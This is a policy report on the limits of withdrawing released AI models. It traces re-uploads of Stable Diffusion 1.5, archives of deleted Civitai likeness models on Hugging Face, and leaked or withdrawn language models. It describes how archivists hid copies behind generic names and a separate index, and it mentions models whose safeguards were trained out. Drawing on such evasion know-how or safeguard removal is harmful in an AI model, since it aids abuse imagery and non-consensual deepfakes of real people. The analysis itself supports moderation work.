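Runway's reason for deleting the model affects what we can conclude from the case. If Runway wanted to reduce harm, it did very little to make the deletion effective. There is no sign that it asked other sites to remove their copies, and it gave the public no safety reason to avoid them.

Civitai kept the model. A spokesperson told Harris and Willner that the company did not know what data version 1.5 had been trained on and would remove it only if there was evidence of misuse. Thorn and the Stanford Internet Observatory had publicly reported over a year earlier, in June 2023, that offenders were using the model. Civitai had also signed up to child-safety principles that Thorn helped write, which include limiting the spread of models used to make abuse material. Later in 2024, Thorn found no sign that Civitai, GitHub or the people who had uploaded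 the model there had taken similar action.

### Copies on the same site

Hugging Face's records date the page for the first important re-upload to 20:40 UTC on 29 August 2024, the day of the deletion. This is the archival copy whose uploader describes one file as hash-identical to Runway's. The archive lists that file at 4.27 gigabytes, which takes just under six minutes to download on a 100-megabit connection. The half-precision version is 2.13 gigabytes. By 20 August 2025, people and programs had downloaded from the archive 673,077 times.

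A second copy became the standard replacement. Its page describes it as a mirror of Runway's deprecated repository with no connection to the company, and later copies use the same wording. The mirror keeps the original's layout, so programmers could repair software that had stopped working by changing one address. Some software now depends on the mirror. In August 2026 the documentation for a converted version on Hugging Face listed the mirror as the source of that version's weights.

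Other people made further copies from these copies. One duplicate of the archive was downloaded only three times in the month before July 2026, so it added little to public access, but it would have been another place to get the model if the archive had disappeared. Companies that run models for paying customers also kept offering version 1.5. DeepInfra, for example, still listed it in September 2025.

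The deletion did not affect the derivatives. When hobbyists train version 1.5 further and save the result, they get a complete set of weights that works even if every copy of the original disappears. In March 2026 one photorealistic derivative had 318,000 monthly downloads, about a fifth as many as the main mirror.

These people openly put the files back on the site from which Runway had removed them, under names that made clear what they were. The archive would have been easy to recognise, because its uploader advertised that the hash was the same. Rebecca Portnoff, Thorn's head of data science, had suggested in 2023 that the industry use hashes to track misused models, as it already does for abuse images. "It's not currently happening," she told O'Brien and Hadero.

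Hugging Face had disabled the old copy of LAION-5B when Thorn complained, so it was able to act against a re-upload, but it left the main mirror of Stable Diffusion 1.5 in place for at least a year and a half. The model's survival there is good evidence that one publisher cannot withdraw a popular model by deleting its own page. It is much weaker evidence of what would happen if the large hosts agreed to keep a model off their sites, because in this case they did not try.

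### What the download counts measure

Hugging Face shows each model's downloads for the previous month but not their history, though stored copies of its pages provide a rough series. The figures for version 1.5 after the deletion come from copies of Hugging Face's *SD v1.5* page from January, April and November 2025, and from a copy of its *Image Generation* model list stored on 11 March 2026. The March count of 1.51 million is the latest available for the mirror.

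The table also includes Stable Diffusion XL, a larger model that Stability AI published in 2023 and never withdrew. Its figures come from Hugging Face's *Text-to-Image History* (May 2024), another Hugging Face listing (April 2025), the March 2026 list, and the user cirimus's collection *stable-diffusion* (June 2026).

| Date | Version 1.5, main page | Version 1.5 for inpainting | Stable Diffusion XL |
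|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | – | – | 5.33 million |
| 3 August 2024 | 5.41 million (Runway's page) | – | – |
| Late August 2024 | over 6 million (Runway's page) | – | – |
| 10 January 2025 | 2.98 million (mirror) | 559,000 | – |
| April 2025 | 3.77 million (mirror) | 3.31 million | 2.46 million |
| 4 November 2025 | 2.36 million (mirror) | 476,000 | – |
| 11 March 2026 | 1.51 million (mirror) | – | 1.78 million |
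| June 2026 | – | – | 1.01 million |

These download counts don't measure how many people use a model, because much of the software that uses one downloads it automatically from a fixed address. A program on a rented server may download the files again each time the server starts, and a programmer's automatic tests may do so each time they run, so one busy user can account for thousands of downloads. *Top 10 Most Popular LLM Models on Hugging Face* (2026), a blog post by the software company Cloudsmith, also treats the counts as a sign that models are built into automated workflows.

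The clearest example is the inpainting column, which covers the mirror's version of the model for filling in a selected part of an existing picture. Its monthly count rose almost sixfold between January and April 2025, then fell to a seventh of the April figure by November. A few large automated systems starting and stopping would explain this pattern more plausibly than millions of people taking up an outdated model in the spring and dropping it by the autumn.

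Hugging Face's download counts also miss much of the model's use. Someone who saved version 1.5 in 2022 can use it every day without appearing in them. The counts exclude downloads from Civitai and every other site, and Hugging Face doesn't track downloads of some converted copies it hosts. Someone who wants the model for abuse has good reason to keep a private copy, so the users who matter most here may be the least likely to be counted.

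Even if downloads are treated as a measure of automated demand, their fall is difficult to attribute to the deletion. Monthly downloads of version 1.5 fell 72 per cent between early August 2024 and March 2026, from 5.41 million to 1.51 million. The drop is 69 per cent if the archive's 163,000 monthly downloads are included. Stable Diffusion XL's monthly downloads fell 67 per cent between May 2024 and March 2026, although nobody had withdrawn it. Both models were ageing, and users had newer ones to choose from.

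The timing is no clearer. By January 2025 the main count for version 1.5 had fallen by 45 per cent, perhaps partly because some programs still pointed to the dead address, but it rose again by April. Stable Diffusion XL fell further than version 1.5 over roughly the period to January, and less over the following year. Meanwhile, downloads from the archive rose from an average of under 60,000 a month in its first year to 163,000 in March 2026. The deletion may well have had an effect of its own, but these numbers aren't enough to isolate it.

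### Offenders' use after the deletion

Thorn published its case study in November 2024, about three months after the deletion. It called Stable Diffusion 1.5 the most popular base model among offenders dedicated to the sexual abuse of children. Specifically, it found that offenders in dark-web communities most often made AI-generated abuse material with models based on version 1.5 and further trained on adult sexual content. Some offenders adapted these models again using pictures of real victims.

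That is strong evidence that the harm did not stop when Runway deleted its page, but weaker evidence about whether the deletion made any difference. Thorn does not give a count of images by model, before or after August 2024. Three months is also a short time for a change to show, since offenders already had their files and could still get the derivatives from public sites. Thorn recommended measuring how common such material is before and after a safety measure, but this case has no such comparison.

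The case study makes one comparison over time, of images rather than models. In Thorn's first sample, from June 2023, photorealistic AI images made up less than 1 per cent of the abuse files in the communities it studied, and in a later sample they were still around 1 per cent. But the share of sampled AI images that looked photorealistic had risen from about 66 to 82.8 per cent. So offenders were getting more convincing results, even though many were building on a base model from 2022. Further training by hobbyists probably explains part of the improvement.

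Thorn argued that even if the makers had cleaned the training data properly in 2022, the benefit would have been limited unless the hobbyists who trained the model further had done the same. Thorn still considered the makers' precautions essential. The argument also applies to withdrawal, since removing the original model does not remove the hobbyists' versions.

In October 2023 the IWF reported on more than 11,000 AI-generated images that had appeared on one dark-web forum in a month, and judged nearly 3,000 of them criminal. Like Thorn, the IWF said in its July 2024 update that AI-generated images were becoming more realistic. Both reports predate the deletion in August 2024, so they don't show which models offenders used afterward.

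The closest evidence for 2026 is the message-board study by Cui and colleagues, but it counts all Stable Diffusion models together, including later ones such as Stable Diffusion XL, so it cannot show that version 1.5 itself was still in heavy use. It also covers a different population from the one Thorn studied. Thorn's finding describes late 2024, and offenders may have moved to newer models since then, as many other users have.

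### The filtered versions vanish too

In 2025 Stable Diffusion 2 and 2.1 also disappeared from their official pages. People who tried to download them or the related inpainting model got an error message. They could not tell whether Stability AI had deleted the files or made them private, and the reason remained unclear. One researcher was in the middle of a project that depended on the models. Other users pointed to unofficial mirrors and advised people to back up whatever was left, about 101 gigabytes in all the available formats.

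The Stable Diffusion 2 models were trained on filtered data and had a far smaller following than version 1.5. In May 2024 the official page for Stable Diffusion 2 had 309,000 monthly downloads, while version 1.5 had over 5 million that summer. No campaign had called for the removal of the Stable Diffusion 2 models, yet users responded to it much as they did to the removal of version 1.5. People mirror models for ordinary reasons, such as keeping software running or repeating an experiment, but those copies are just as useful to someone who wants the model for abuse.

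After the removals, two of the more cautious versions were gone from the official pages, but version 1.4, the direct predecessor of 1.5, was still available from the research group that helped create it. Version 1.4 had 396,000 monthly downloads in March 2026 and 449,000 in July, according to a user's collection, wangdali521's *sd*. Its users had learned to switch off the safety checker before version 1.5 came out.

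## Likeness models removed from Civitai, 2025 to 2026

In May 2025 Civitai banned models of real people, then deleted at least 50,000 of them. Most were probably adapters for base models such as Stable Diffusion 1.5, which Civitai had kept on its site in 2024. In July 2025 a journalist found over 5,000 of the deleted models on Hugging Face.

DeepNude and Stable Diffusion 1.5 were single, heavily downloaded products that their own publishers withdrew. Civitai, by contrast, removed models that other people had uploaded, and many of those uploaders would have preferred to keep them up. The models ranged from very popular to rarely downloaded. Researchers had a list of what Civitai deleted, so it is possible to estimate what share reappeared.

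### What Civitai hosted before the ban

Two research groups measured the likeness models on Civitai shortly before the ban. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, collected the site's records for every model tagged "Celebrity" by its uploader. After an initial check, they concluded that almost all of these models were meant to produce photorealistic pictures of identifiable people. By December 2024 there were 34,439 of them, with 14.9 million downloads since November 2022.

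That is an average of about 430 downloads per model. The 100 most popular models, 0.3 per cent of the total, had about 1.43 million downloads, or 9.6 per cent of all downloads.

Most of the tags did not indicate whether a model depicted a man or a woman, so the researchers labelled a smaller set by hand. They searched Civitai and Hugging Face for models whose names included Stable Diffusion or Flux, a newer family of image generators. They dropped plain copies of base models and little-used models, such as those with fewer than 250 downloads on Civitai, which left 15,349. About 2,080 of these were likeness models, and 96 per cent of those depicted women, judging by the names. The percentage therefore describes the more popular likeness models.

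Many of the women were not widely known. More than 1,000 of the "Celebrity" models also had a tag referring to Instagram, and one of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers there. The researchers did not generate any pictures, for ethical reasons, so they could not measure how many of the models produced sexual ones. About 14.5 per cent of the models had the tag "sexy". At the time, Civitai banned suggestive pictures of real people from its pages but allowed models of real people as long as the sample pictures were acceptable.

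In *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, Wagner and Cetinic (2025) used a different label, the "person of interest" flag in Civitai's records for models that imitate real people. They downloaded the records of all 231,252 models on the site as of 19 January 2025. Of these, 221,304 were adapters, and 33,804 of the adapters (15.27 per cent) had the flag.

They also tried to identify the people the likeness models depicted. They extracted names from the file names, then had three language models identify each person. They kept an answer only when at least two agreed on the name and country and all three agreed on gender. After they merged likeness models of the same person, the list had 8,243 people. Language models can misidentify people, and they can only recognise those with some public record, so the list would mostly miss private individuals.

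The two totals differ by less than 2 per cent, although one group relied on uploaders' tags and the other on a field in the site's records. This suggests that the rough scale is right, but the groups may not have counted the same models.

The later figure of 50,000 deleted models is about 50% higher than Wagner and Cetinic's count, partly because the number of models had grown. Hawkins and colleagues counted almost 2,400 new "Celebrity" models in December 2024 alone. If uploads continued at that pace, Civitai would have added almost 10,000 more between Wagner and Cetinic's count and the ban, for a total of around 44,000. The rest could be models with neither label, or the result of faster uploads, which had jumped after the release of Flux in August 2024. The list of deletions may also count different versions of the same model separately.

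Making a likeness model takes little data or computing power. According to Hawkins and colleagues, many uploaders said they had used as few as 20 pictures of a person, although some of the most popular models used around 200. One tutorial advertised a training time of 15 minutes on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, which a high-end home computer can have. The ban therefore mattered most to people who would download a finished model but wouldn't train their own.

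### The ban and the notice Civitai gave

Civitai tightened its rules on real people in two steps. The first followed pressure from its payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. Civitai banned several kinds of extreme content, made content showing real people harder to find, and stopped people from earning money from it. The company wrote that some things had to change "in order to continue operating".

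On 23 May 2025, Civitai announced that it would ban all likeness models. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* again points to the payment processors, along with the outlet's own reporting on the site. Civitai partly attributed the ban to new AI rules in the United States and Europe. In a later version of their paper, Wagner and Cetinic note that the announcement presented the ban mainly as a matter of compliance and contained little about ethics.

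Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, who had counted the models, welcomed the decision. On 27 May they added a note to their press release, *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* (2025), saying that Civitai would remove all 35,000 models in their study. 404 Media expected the ban to significantly hamper the making of non-consensual pornography, "at least temporarily".

A site trying to keep its payment providers has to remove the models from its own pages, but it has much less reason to care where they are posted next. There is no public sign that Civitai warned other hosts or gave them a list of the models it was deleting, although it already identified every model by its SHA-256 hash.

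Civitai also promised the original uploaders "a short period of time" before the models disappeared, presumably so that they could save their own work, and this gave other people time to save it too. According to 404 Media, some users had begun organising an archive earlier in May, after the rule changes that followed pressure from payment processors, and they sped up once Civitai announced the ban. They downloaded likeness models from Civitai and uploaded them to Hugging Face, and some of them automated the process.

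Deleting the models without warning would not have prevented this completely, because people had already downloaded them millions of times and most uploaders probably still had their own files. But it would have made the obscure models much harder to archive. Anyone could download them from Civitai during the grace period. Without that period, an archivist would have had to find one of the few people who had a copy.

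### The copies on Hugging Face

In July 2025, 404 Media searched for the deleted models and found over 5,000 of them on Hugging Face. It used a spreadsheet from the researchers Wagner and Cetinic, who had compared what was on Civitai before and after the ban. The spreadsheet listed each deleted model's name, former address and hash.

An ordinary search of the site would not have found the copies. Their uploaders had given them generic names, and nothing on their pages revealed whom they depicted. The archivists ran a separate website that identified each file and linked to it. 404 Media looked up the researchers' entries there.

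Hugging Face stored thousands of files that looked meaningless, while the index, on a separate site, held the descriptions and links needed to recognise them. If the index had closed, the files would have survived, but a newcomer would have had no practical way of finding the right one. However, anyone who had saved the index could have put it online again, because it was only a table of names and addresses.

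Before the ban, Hugging Face hosted far fewer models that were recognisable as likeness models. Hawkins and colleagues found 197 there in December 2024, each with at least ten downloads a month. Their search relied on models' names and descriptions, so it would have missed most of the later re-uploads.

The archive was still almost as useful as before when Transformer, a publication about AI policy, followed up on the story in *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. Transformer reported that the material was not hard to find with the index, and that just a few users seemed to have uploaded much of it.

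### What one in ten measures

The 5,000 copies equal about 10 per cent of the 50,000 models Civitai deleted. This is a rough estimate because both figures are minimums. If Civitai had deleted 60,000 models, for example, the same 5,000 copies would be about 8 per cent.

Far more than 10 per cent of the deleted models must have survived somewhere. 404 Media counted only copies on one site that were listed in one index, and it did not report whether it had checked every entry on the list. The archivists were also still working, with hundreds of people in their chat group. Wagner and Cetinic point out that people could keep the models on their own computers, share them privately or move them to other sites. The models' makers are the most obvious people to have copies.

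Researchers had also downloaded some of the models, to study rather than use them. Wagner and Cetinic studied the 40,000 most popular models on Civitai, including models of real people, and read the training information stored in the adapter files. This doesn't mean that they kept or shared the files.

About nine in ten of the deleted models had not reappeared publicly in the places 404 Media searched. Before the ban, a person could have found any of them on Civitai in a few seconds. Some of the missing models may have been available elsewhere, but people are more likely to give up with each extra place they have to search.

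The archive could probably meet more than 10 per cent of demand, because some models were downloaded far more than others. Archivists had good reason to save the popular models first, and more people would have had copies of them to contribute. If the archivists saved all of the 100 most popular models in Hawkins and colleagues' study, those alone would have accounted for almost a tenth of past downloads, and the other 4,900 would have added to that. Nobody has published download counts for the models that came back, so how much higher the share was is unknown.

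The estimate also covers only one point in time, about two months after the announcement. Uploads continued after July, and Hugging Face removed some of the files. No published study has repeated the comparison, so nobody outside the archive knows whether the share in December 2026 is above or below 10 per cent.

Wagner and Cetinic conclude that models released into an open ecosystem "cannot be fully recalled". The evidence supports this, because some of the removed models survived and reappeared, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that removing them made no difference to what a stranger could get.

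### Hugging Face's rules

Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) called consent a core value and said that the policy covered how people's identities are represented. The rules that Hawkins and colleagues read banned sexual content made without the consent of the people it represented, as well as any content "published without the explicit consent of the people represented". On a plain reading, the second rule covered likeness models whether or not they were sexual.

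Hugging Face seems to have dropped the broader rule shortly before Civitai's ban. *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a page from ConductAtlas, which monitors companies' terms, dates the current text to 10 April 2025. When 404 Media read the policy that July, it found nothing that explicitly banned models of real people. The text still prohibited sexual content "created without explicit consent", according to ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*.

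The narrower rule is harder to apply to an adapter than to a picture because people can use the same adapter to make an ordinary portrait or a sexual image. Gorwa and Veale (2023) describe model moderation as a difficult policy problem, partly because of the content inside a model. 404 Media gives the example of two re-uploaded models of the Russian president, which people might want for satire, but adds that the vast majority depicted female celebrities. Its earlier reporting had shown people using such models to make sexual images without consent.

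Hugging Face could already act under its existing rules, though. ConductAtlas quotes a clause that lets the company moderate other types of content as the technology changes, with consent again as "a core value". The policy also lets it remove files and suspend or close accounts. Some of the re-uploaded models broke even the narrow rule, because their file names or descriptions advertised a sexual purpose.

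Hugging Face's policy was still dated April 2025 when ConductAtlas last captured it on 21 October 2026. The company had therefore made no recorded change to its written rules in response to the re-uploads.

### Removal after complaints

Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions in July 2025. About a week later, it told Transformer that its team was always working to identify content that broke its guidelines, including content people reported, and invited Transformer to report any it knew of. It did not answer a follow-up question about whether it was looking for the models itself.

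Transformer sent Hugging Face a list of model addresses, and by 24 July the company had removed some of the models. The most prolific uploaders kept their accounts, and a brief further search found many more of their models. Transformer argued that a company worth $4.5 billion should not depend on journalists to find material that clearly broke its rules. It also contrasted the company's conduct with an article in which its executives had called deepfake pornography a "massively harmful practice".

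Eleven months later, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* (25 June 2026) reported that Hugging Face had removed some or all of the content of the users identified in 2025, including a model that produced sexual images of a teenage-looking actress. Most of these users still seemed to have accounts. The site still hosted many other likeness models, including more than a dozen from one user intended for making fake nudes of people in and around politics. Hugging Face did not comment before publication.

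Transformer does not give a total, so its two investigations cannot show whether the number of likeness models on the site rose or fell. They do show that Hugging Face removed models that outsiders had reported and left similar ones up. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* describes an earlier case that followed the same pattern. A co-founder took down a model that imitated the Chinese president's singing, partly because impersonation without consent broke the site's terms, but models that did the same with Joe Biden's voice stayed up.

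The pattern continued into the autumn of 2026 with a model marketed for cyberattacks. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that Hugging Face removed the model, left comparable ones in place and did not explain why it treated them differently.

Banning the busiest uploaders might have achieved more than removing files one at a time. Hawkins and colleagues found that 2,804 people had uploaded the "Celebrity" models on Civitai. One user had uploaded 975 of the models, while almost half of the uploaders had shared only one. If uploads to Hugging Face were as concentrated as Transformer's reporting suggests, closing a few accounts would have taken down a large part of the archive. Their owners could have opened new accounts, but they would have had to re-upload thousands of files and update the index.

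### What a list of hashes could do

Hugging Face could also have used the hashes of the deleted models to detect copies. A host can compute the hash of each new upload and compare it with a list of hashes of files it wants to block. If the hash is on the list, the host can refuse the upload or send it to a moderator. It can run the same check on files it already stores.

A SHA-256 hash takes up 32 bytes, so a list of 50,000 would need only 1.6 megabytes. Matching by hash would work even for files with generic names. A moderator would not have to work out what a matched adapter does, because Civitai had already classified it as a model of a real person. The moderator would only need to decide whether the site's rules allowed it.

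Finding the copies on Hugging Face would have been unusually easy in July 2025. Wagner and Cetinic had the list of models, and a journalist had used it to find over 5,000 copies without special access to Hugging Face's systems. The company could probably have found at least as many by checking its own files. There is no public evidence that it did so, or that it has since blocked known likeness models at upload.

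Hawkins and colleagues report that Civitai had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for making child sexual abuse material and was removing about 5 to 10 such models a month. They took this as a sign that removal can work when the host itself looks for the material. The figures come from Civitai and don't measure how many such models got through.

A hash list would still miss any adapter that someone had re-saved in another format or at lower precision, or whose descriptive text had changed. A host can handle changed text by hashing only the weights, but it would need fingerprinting to catch copies whose weights had changed. A newly trained model of the same person would escape both checks, because its weights would be different from the start.

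Altering the files would also have caused problems for the archivists, because an unchanged hash lets users confirm that a copy is the model they were looking for. Civitai's picture records also identify the models used to make each picture by number or hash, so a re-saved adapter would no longer match them. The archivists could have kept a table of old and new hashes, but users would have had to trust it. A hash block would therefore have stopped re-uploads of unaltered files and made more work for anyone who altered them first.

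Hosts would still have to agree on who maintains the list. StopNCII is a precedent for pictures. It lets people compute hashes of their own intimate images, which participating platforms use to find and block copies. Wagner and Cetinic mention it as one way to support people affected by this kind of abuse. This approach would not transfer directly to likeness models, because the person depicted usually doesn't have the adapter and may not know that it exists. The host that removes a model has the file, so it can supply the hash much more easily.

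Such a list would have more effect if a few sites carried most of the traffic, which appears to be true of explicit AI video. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) found that a disproportionate share of these videos came from a small number of models, and that people obtained variants of these models largely through a handful of sites, including Civitai. An agreement among those sites would cover many of the places where a newcomer is likely to look, though it would not affect private copies.

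### Tools that don't need a likeness model

By the summer of 2026, attention had moved from likeness models to image editors, which alter a photograph the user supplies. Like DeepNude, these editors do not need a separate model for each person.

In *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) tested such tools on Hugging Face for AI Forensics, a European watchdog group. The site lets users publish small web applications that run a model in the browser. The researchers prompted the models behind the nine top-ranked image-editing applications to undress a woman in an AI-generated photograph, and seven did. They also used a language model to read the code of popular applications that produce images or video. Only 3 per cent contained any check on the output, and none checked what users put in.

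To find out what people wanted from these tools, the researchers published image editors that recorded each request and returned an error message. They received 1,081 different requests in a week, of which 73 per cent were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83 per cent were to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in the picture. Only 3.6 per cent of all requests involved somebody recognisable, although the researchers could not tell how many of the others involved real people. The sample is small and limited to a few applications, and a language model did most of the classification.

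Still, the result suggests a limit to what the Civitai ban could have achieved by 2026. The shared likeness models mostly depicted women with some public profile, but most users of these editors supplied pictures of people who were not publicly known, so deleting every likeness model would not have affected those requests. It would have protected some of the women depicted from one convenient method, while other methods were becoming easier.

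The audit drew a stronger official response than the re-uploads had. *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that France's high commissioner for children referred the matter to the European Commission and two French authorities. In a letter dated 30 July 2026, US Senator Maggie Hassan asked how many tools Hugging Face had removed and what safeguards it used, and requested answers by 20 August (Joint Economic Committee, 2026).

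According to Hassan's letter, Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers of these tools adopted. It also reportedly said that it was not technically possible to filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform. That may be a fair objection for 1.5 million applications built by different people in different ways. It does not apply to hash checks on stored files, which the host can do without running a model or seeing its outputs.

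New laws may change what hosts have to do. In June 2026 Transformer wrote that Britain had passed a law against distributing tools for making such images but had not yet brought it into force. Bouchaud and Semenzin describe a European Union ban, due to take effect on 2 December 2026, on AI systems that are designed to make intimate images of people without their consent or that lack reasonable safeguards against doing so. An adapter cannot make a picture by itself, so it is unclear how far the ban would apply to an archive of likeness models.

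## Language models and release policy, 2019 to 2026

Much of the argument about whether a release can be undone concerns language models, which write text and computer code, because people fear that they could one day help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a large cyberattack. When OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019, its main reasons were the risk of misuse and the need for time. When it delayed another model in 2025, one reason it gave was that nobody can take back weights after releasing them. Between those years, three language models leaked or were withdrawn, and copies of each kept circulating.

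### GPT-2 and the case for waiting

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but published only a small version. It explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people might use the full model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text on a large scale. OpenAI knew that other researchers could build something similar, but it hoped that withholding the weights would limit how many groups did so at first and give everyone more time to discuss the consequences. This argument for delay would have held even if OpenAI could have recalled the model later.

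OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes during 2019: 124 million weights in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, describes this as staged release, meant to leave time between sizes to study risks and benefits. Outside partners tested the larger versions while the public had only the smaller ones. In August OpenAI wrote that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million version, could still change its plan to release the largest. It described no way to withdraw a version already released. Staged release therefore lets a developer decide only whether to release the next version, on the assumption that earlier releases are permanent.

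By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but it knew of no public release of a model as large as the full version. Withholding the full-size model therefore kept it from the public for at least six months, partly because some other developers, including Hugging Face, also chose to stage their releases.

By November 2019 others had released larger models than GPT-2. Partners at Cornell University had found that readers gave the full GPT-2 model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version already public, so releasing the full model seemed to add little. OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse, though it admitted that it could not know of every threat and that determined people could replicate such models without a release. Nobody tried to withdraw GPT-2, so we don't know what a withdrawal would have achieved,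 but the larger models show that a capability can spread without anyone copying the original model's files.

A staged release also fails if the unreleased version leaks. In 2022 Stability AI let people use Stable Diffusion on its own servers and planned to publish the weights later. The weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version opened, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

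### Three language models that kept circulating

The table covers Meta's LLaMA, Microsoft's WizardLM-2 and GPT-4chan, which a YouTuber trained on forum posts. The size of GPT-4chan comes from a surviving copy, and the other sizes are estimates based on an assumed two bytes per weight.

| Model | Size | Time in public | Reason for removal | Still obtainable later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4chan (2022) | 24 GB | Probably under three weeks | Risk of automated abuse | A full copy on the same host in September 2025 |
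| LLaMA (2023) | 14 to 130 GB each, 236 GB for all four | Leaked after a week; notice about 17 days later | Copyright | A torrent that needed no host; an official successor from July 2023 |
| WizardLM-2 (2024) | 14 GB and 282 GB | Hours | Missed toxicity test | Re-uploads and commercial services in 2026 |

Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher and YouTuber, presented GPT-4chan in a video on 3 June 2022 (The Gradient, 2022). He had trained it on posts from the message board 4chan and then let it post there on its own more than 30,000 times. He also put the weights on Hugging Face. In *Decision to Post*, a discussion on the model's page, KCramer asked why he had let it loose unfiltered. A doctor and safety researcher in the same thread wanted people to have to apply for access, as they do for sensitive medical data. A defender of the model asked for one concrete harm that was possible with it but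 not with older public models or a list of swear words.

Hugging Face's chief executive called the experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate" but at first kept the model up because he thought researchers could learn from it. He required a clear warning and switched off the tool that let visitors run the model on the page. Users objected that anyone with the weights could still generate abuse automatically, which they saw as the greater danger. One pointed out that the model had already been downloaded over a thousand times. Hugging Face then quickly added a feature for restricting downloads, and later disabled access altogether. The Gradient's account seems to have been published before an open letter of 21 June, so the model was probably open to everyone for less than three weeks.

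That was long enough for people to copy the model. When somebody complained about the new restriction, another user replied with links to copies he had posted elsewhere. In September 2025, a 24.2-gigabyte copy had been on Hugging Face itself for over two years.

On 24 February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of four models with 7 to 65 billion weights, only to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. A week later a torrent of the whole package appeared on 4chan, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, and users soon put the models on GitHub and Hugging Face.

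Meta's takedown notice to GitHub, dated 20 March 2023, relied on copyright and did not mention safety (Meta, 2023). Meta named one repository, apparently a tool for downloading LLaMA, and said that all or most of its forks also infringed Meta's rights. Because the network had more than 100 repositories, GitHub applied the notice to all 403. This one complaint had far more effect than the journalists' reports about likeness models had on Hugging Face.

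Much of what GitHub removed was probably directions for getting the files rather than the files themselves, and the torrent did not depend on GitHub. Downloading all four models on a 100-megabit connection would take a little over five hours, and downloading just the smallest would take about 19 minutes.

It is hard to tell how much the takedown reduced access, because Meta released a successor soon afterwards. Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* (2023) is dated 18 July 2023, less than four months after the notice, and sets terms for copying, changing and sharing the new model. Most newcomers then had little reason to look for leaked copies of the older one.

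WizardLM-2 is a better test of whether a fast withdrawal works. Researchers at Microsoft Research Asia released it on 15 April 2024 and deleted it a few hours later. They said they had "accidentally missed" a safety test that Microsoft requires. According to a report quoted by Slashdot, the company's Deployment Safety Board must approve each model after checking whether it will, for example, create violent or disturbing content. By the following week, several people had re-uploaded the model, and 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* concluded that nobody could now effectively remove it from the internet.

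The larger version has 141 billion weights and takes up 282 gigabytes. Downloading it would take over six hours on a 100-megabit connection, so someone at home might well not have finished before Microsoft deleted it. On a gigabit connection, it takes less than 40 minutes. A large file may therefore reduce the number of people who get a copy in time, but one person with a fast server can supply everyone else.

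Companies that ran models for customers also kept WizardLM-2 available. OctoAI, which had launched it just before the withdrawal, continued to offer it and published its own toxicity test. In April 2026 DeepInfra still listed the smaller version (*WizardLM-2-7B*, 2024). A re-upload of the larger version, Hugging Face's *WizardLM-2-8x22B*, had 9,808 downloads in the month before July 2026. teiss reported that Microsoft's researchers had promised to run the missing test and release the model again, but people could get it without waiting for that release.

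The withdrawal may still have kept one version from the public. Microsoft's announcement described a third version, with 70 billion weights. The re-uploader's page links to a copy of the smallest version but not to a copy of this one. Microsoft had probably not yet posted its weights when it deleted the others, so nobody outside the company had been able to download them.

The case offers almost no evidence about harm, because Microsoft had missed a test rather than found the model dangerous. The larger version was also built on a public model from Mistral AI, so anyone who wanted to misuse it would have had a reasonable substitute even if every copy had disappeared.

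### OpenAI's delay in 2025

After GPT-2, OpenAI did not release the weights of its main language models. In early 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about releasing weights, but that not everyone at OpenAI agreed. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced Altman's comments on his blog.

By July the company had a model almost ready. On 11 July Altman postponed the release, planned for the following week, so that OpenAI could run more safety tests and review "high-risk areas". Once released, the model could not be retired as OpenAI could retire a model on its own servers. "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," Altman wrote in a post quoted by Gizmodo (2025). His colleague Aidan Clark wrote, "This one can't be deprecated," according to The Decoder (2025).

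The delay lasted 25 days. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, reported the release of two versions on 5 August. They take up about 65 and 14 gigabytes. OpenAI needed 2.1 million hours on H100s, a type of data-centre chip, to train the larger one, but anyone with a 100-megabit-per-second connection can copy it in about an hour and a half.

In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI warned that attackers could train the safeguards out of the model, and that it would then have no way to add protections or revoke access. Testing only the model it meant to publish would therefore have missed much of the risk, so OpenAI made harmful versions of the larger model by training it further for biological and chemical tasks and for cyberattacks. It did not release these versions. An internal safety group reviewed the results and concluded that, even with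 OpenAI's best training methods, the model did not reach the level of danger the company calls "High" in either area.

OpenAI also concluded that the release would not significantly advance what people could already do in biology with public models, because in most of the tests at least one existing open model performed nearly as well as the deliberately harmful version.

This comparison makes sense for a single release, but if releases are permanent, each new public model raises the baseline for the next developer. A series of developers could each correctly report that they had added little, while the total increase became large. The baseline could fall only if somebody managed to withdraw the earlier models. A fixed limit, such as OpenAI's "High" threshold, avoids this problem because it does not change when other companies release models.

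### Removals in 2026

It is hard to find a developer that withdrew an open-weight language model in 2026 for stated safety reasons. The nearest case is Hugging Face's removal of a model marketed for cyberattacks, but Hugging Face was the model's host, not its developer. Stokel-Walker reports that in July the site had more than 6,500 models with tags such as "uncensored" or "abliterated", which mean that someone has removed the safeguards. Many were still there in November. Most such models are altered versions of somebody else's release, so the original developer could delete its own page without affecting them.

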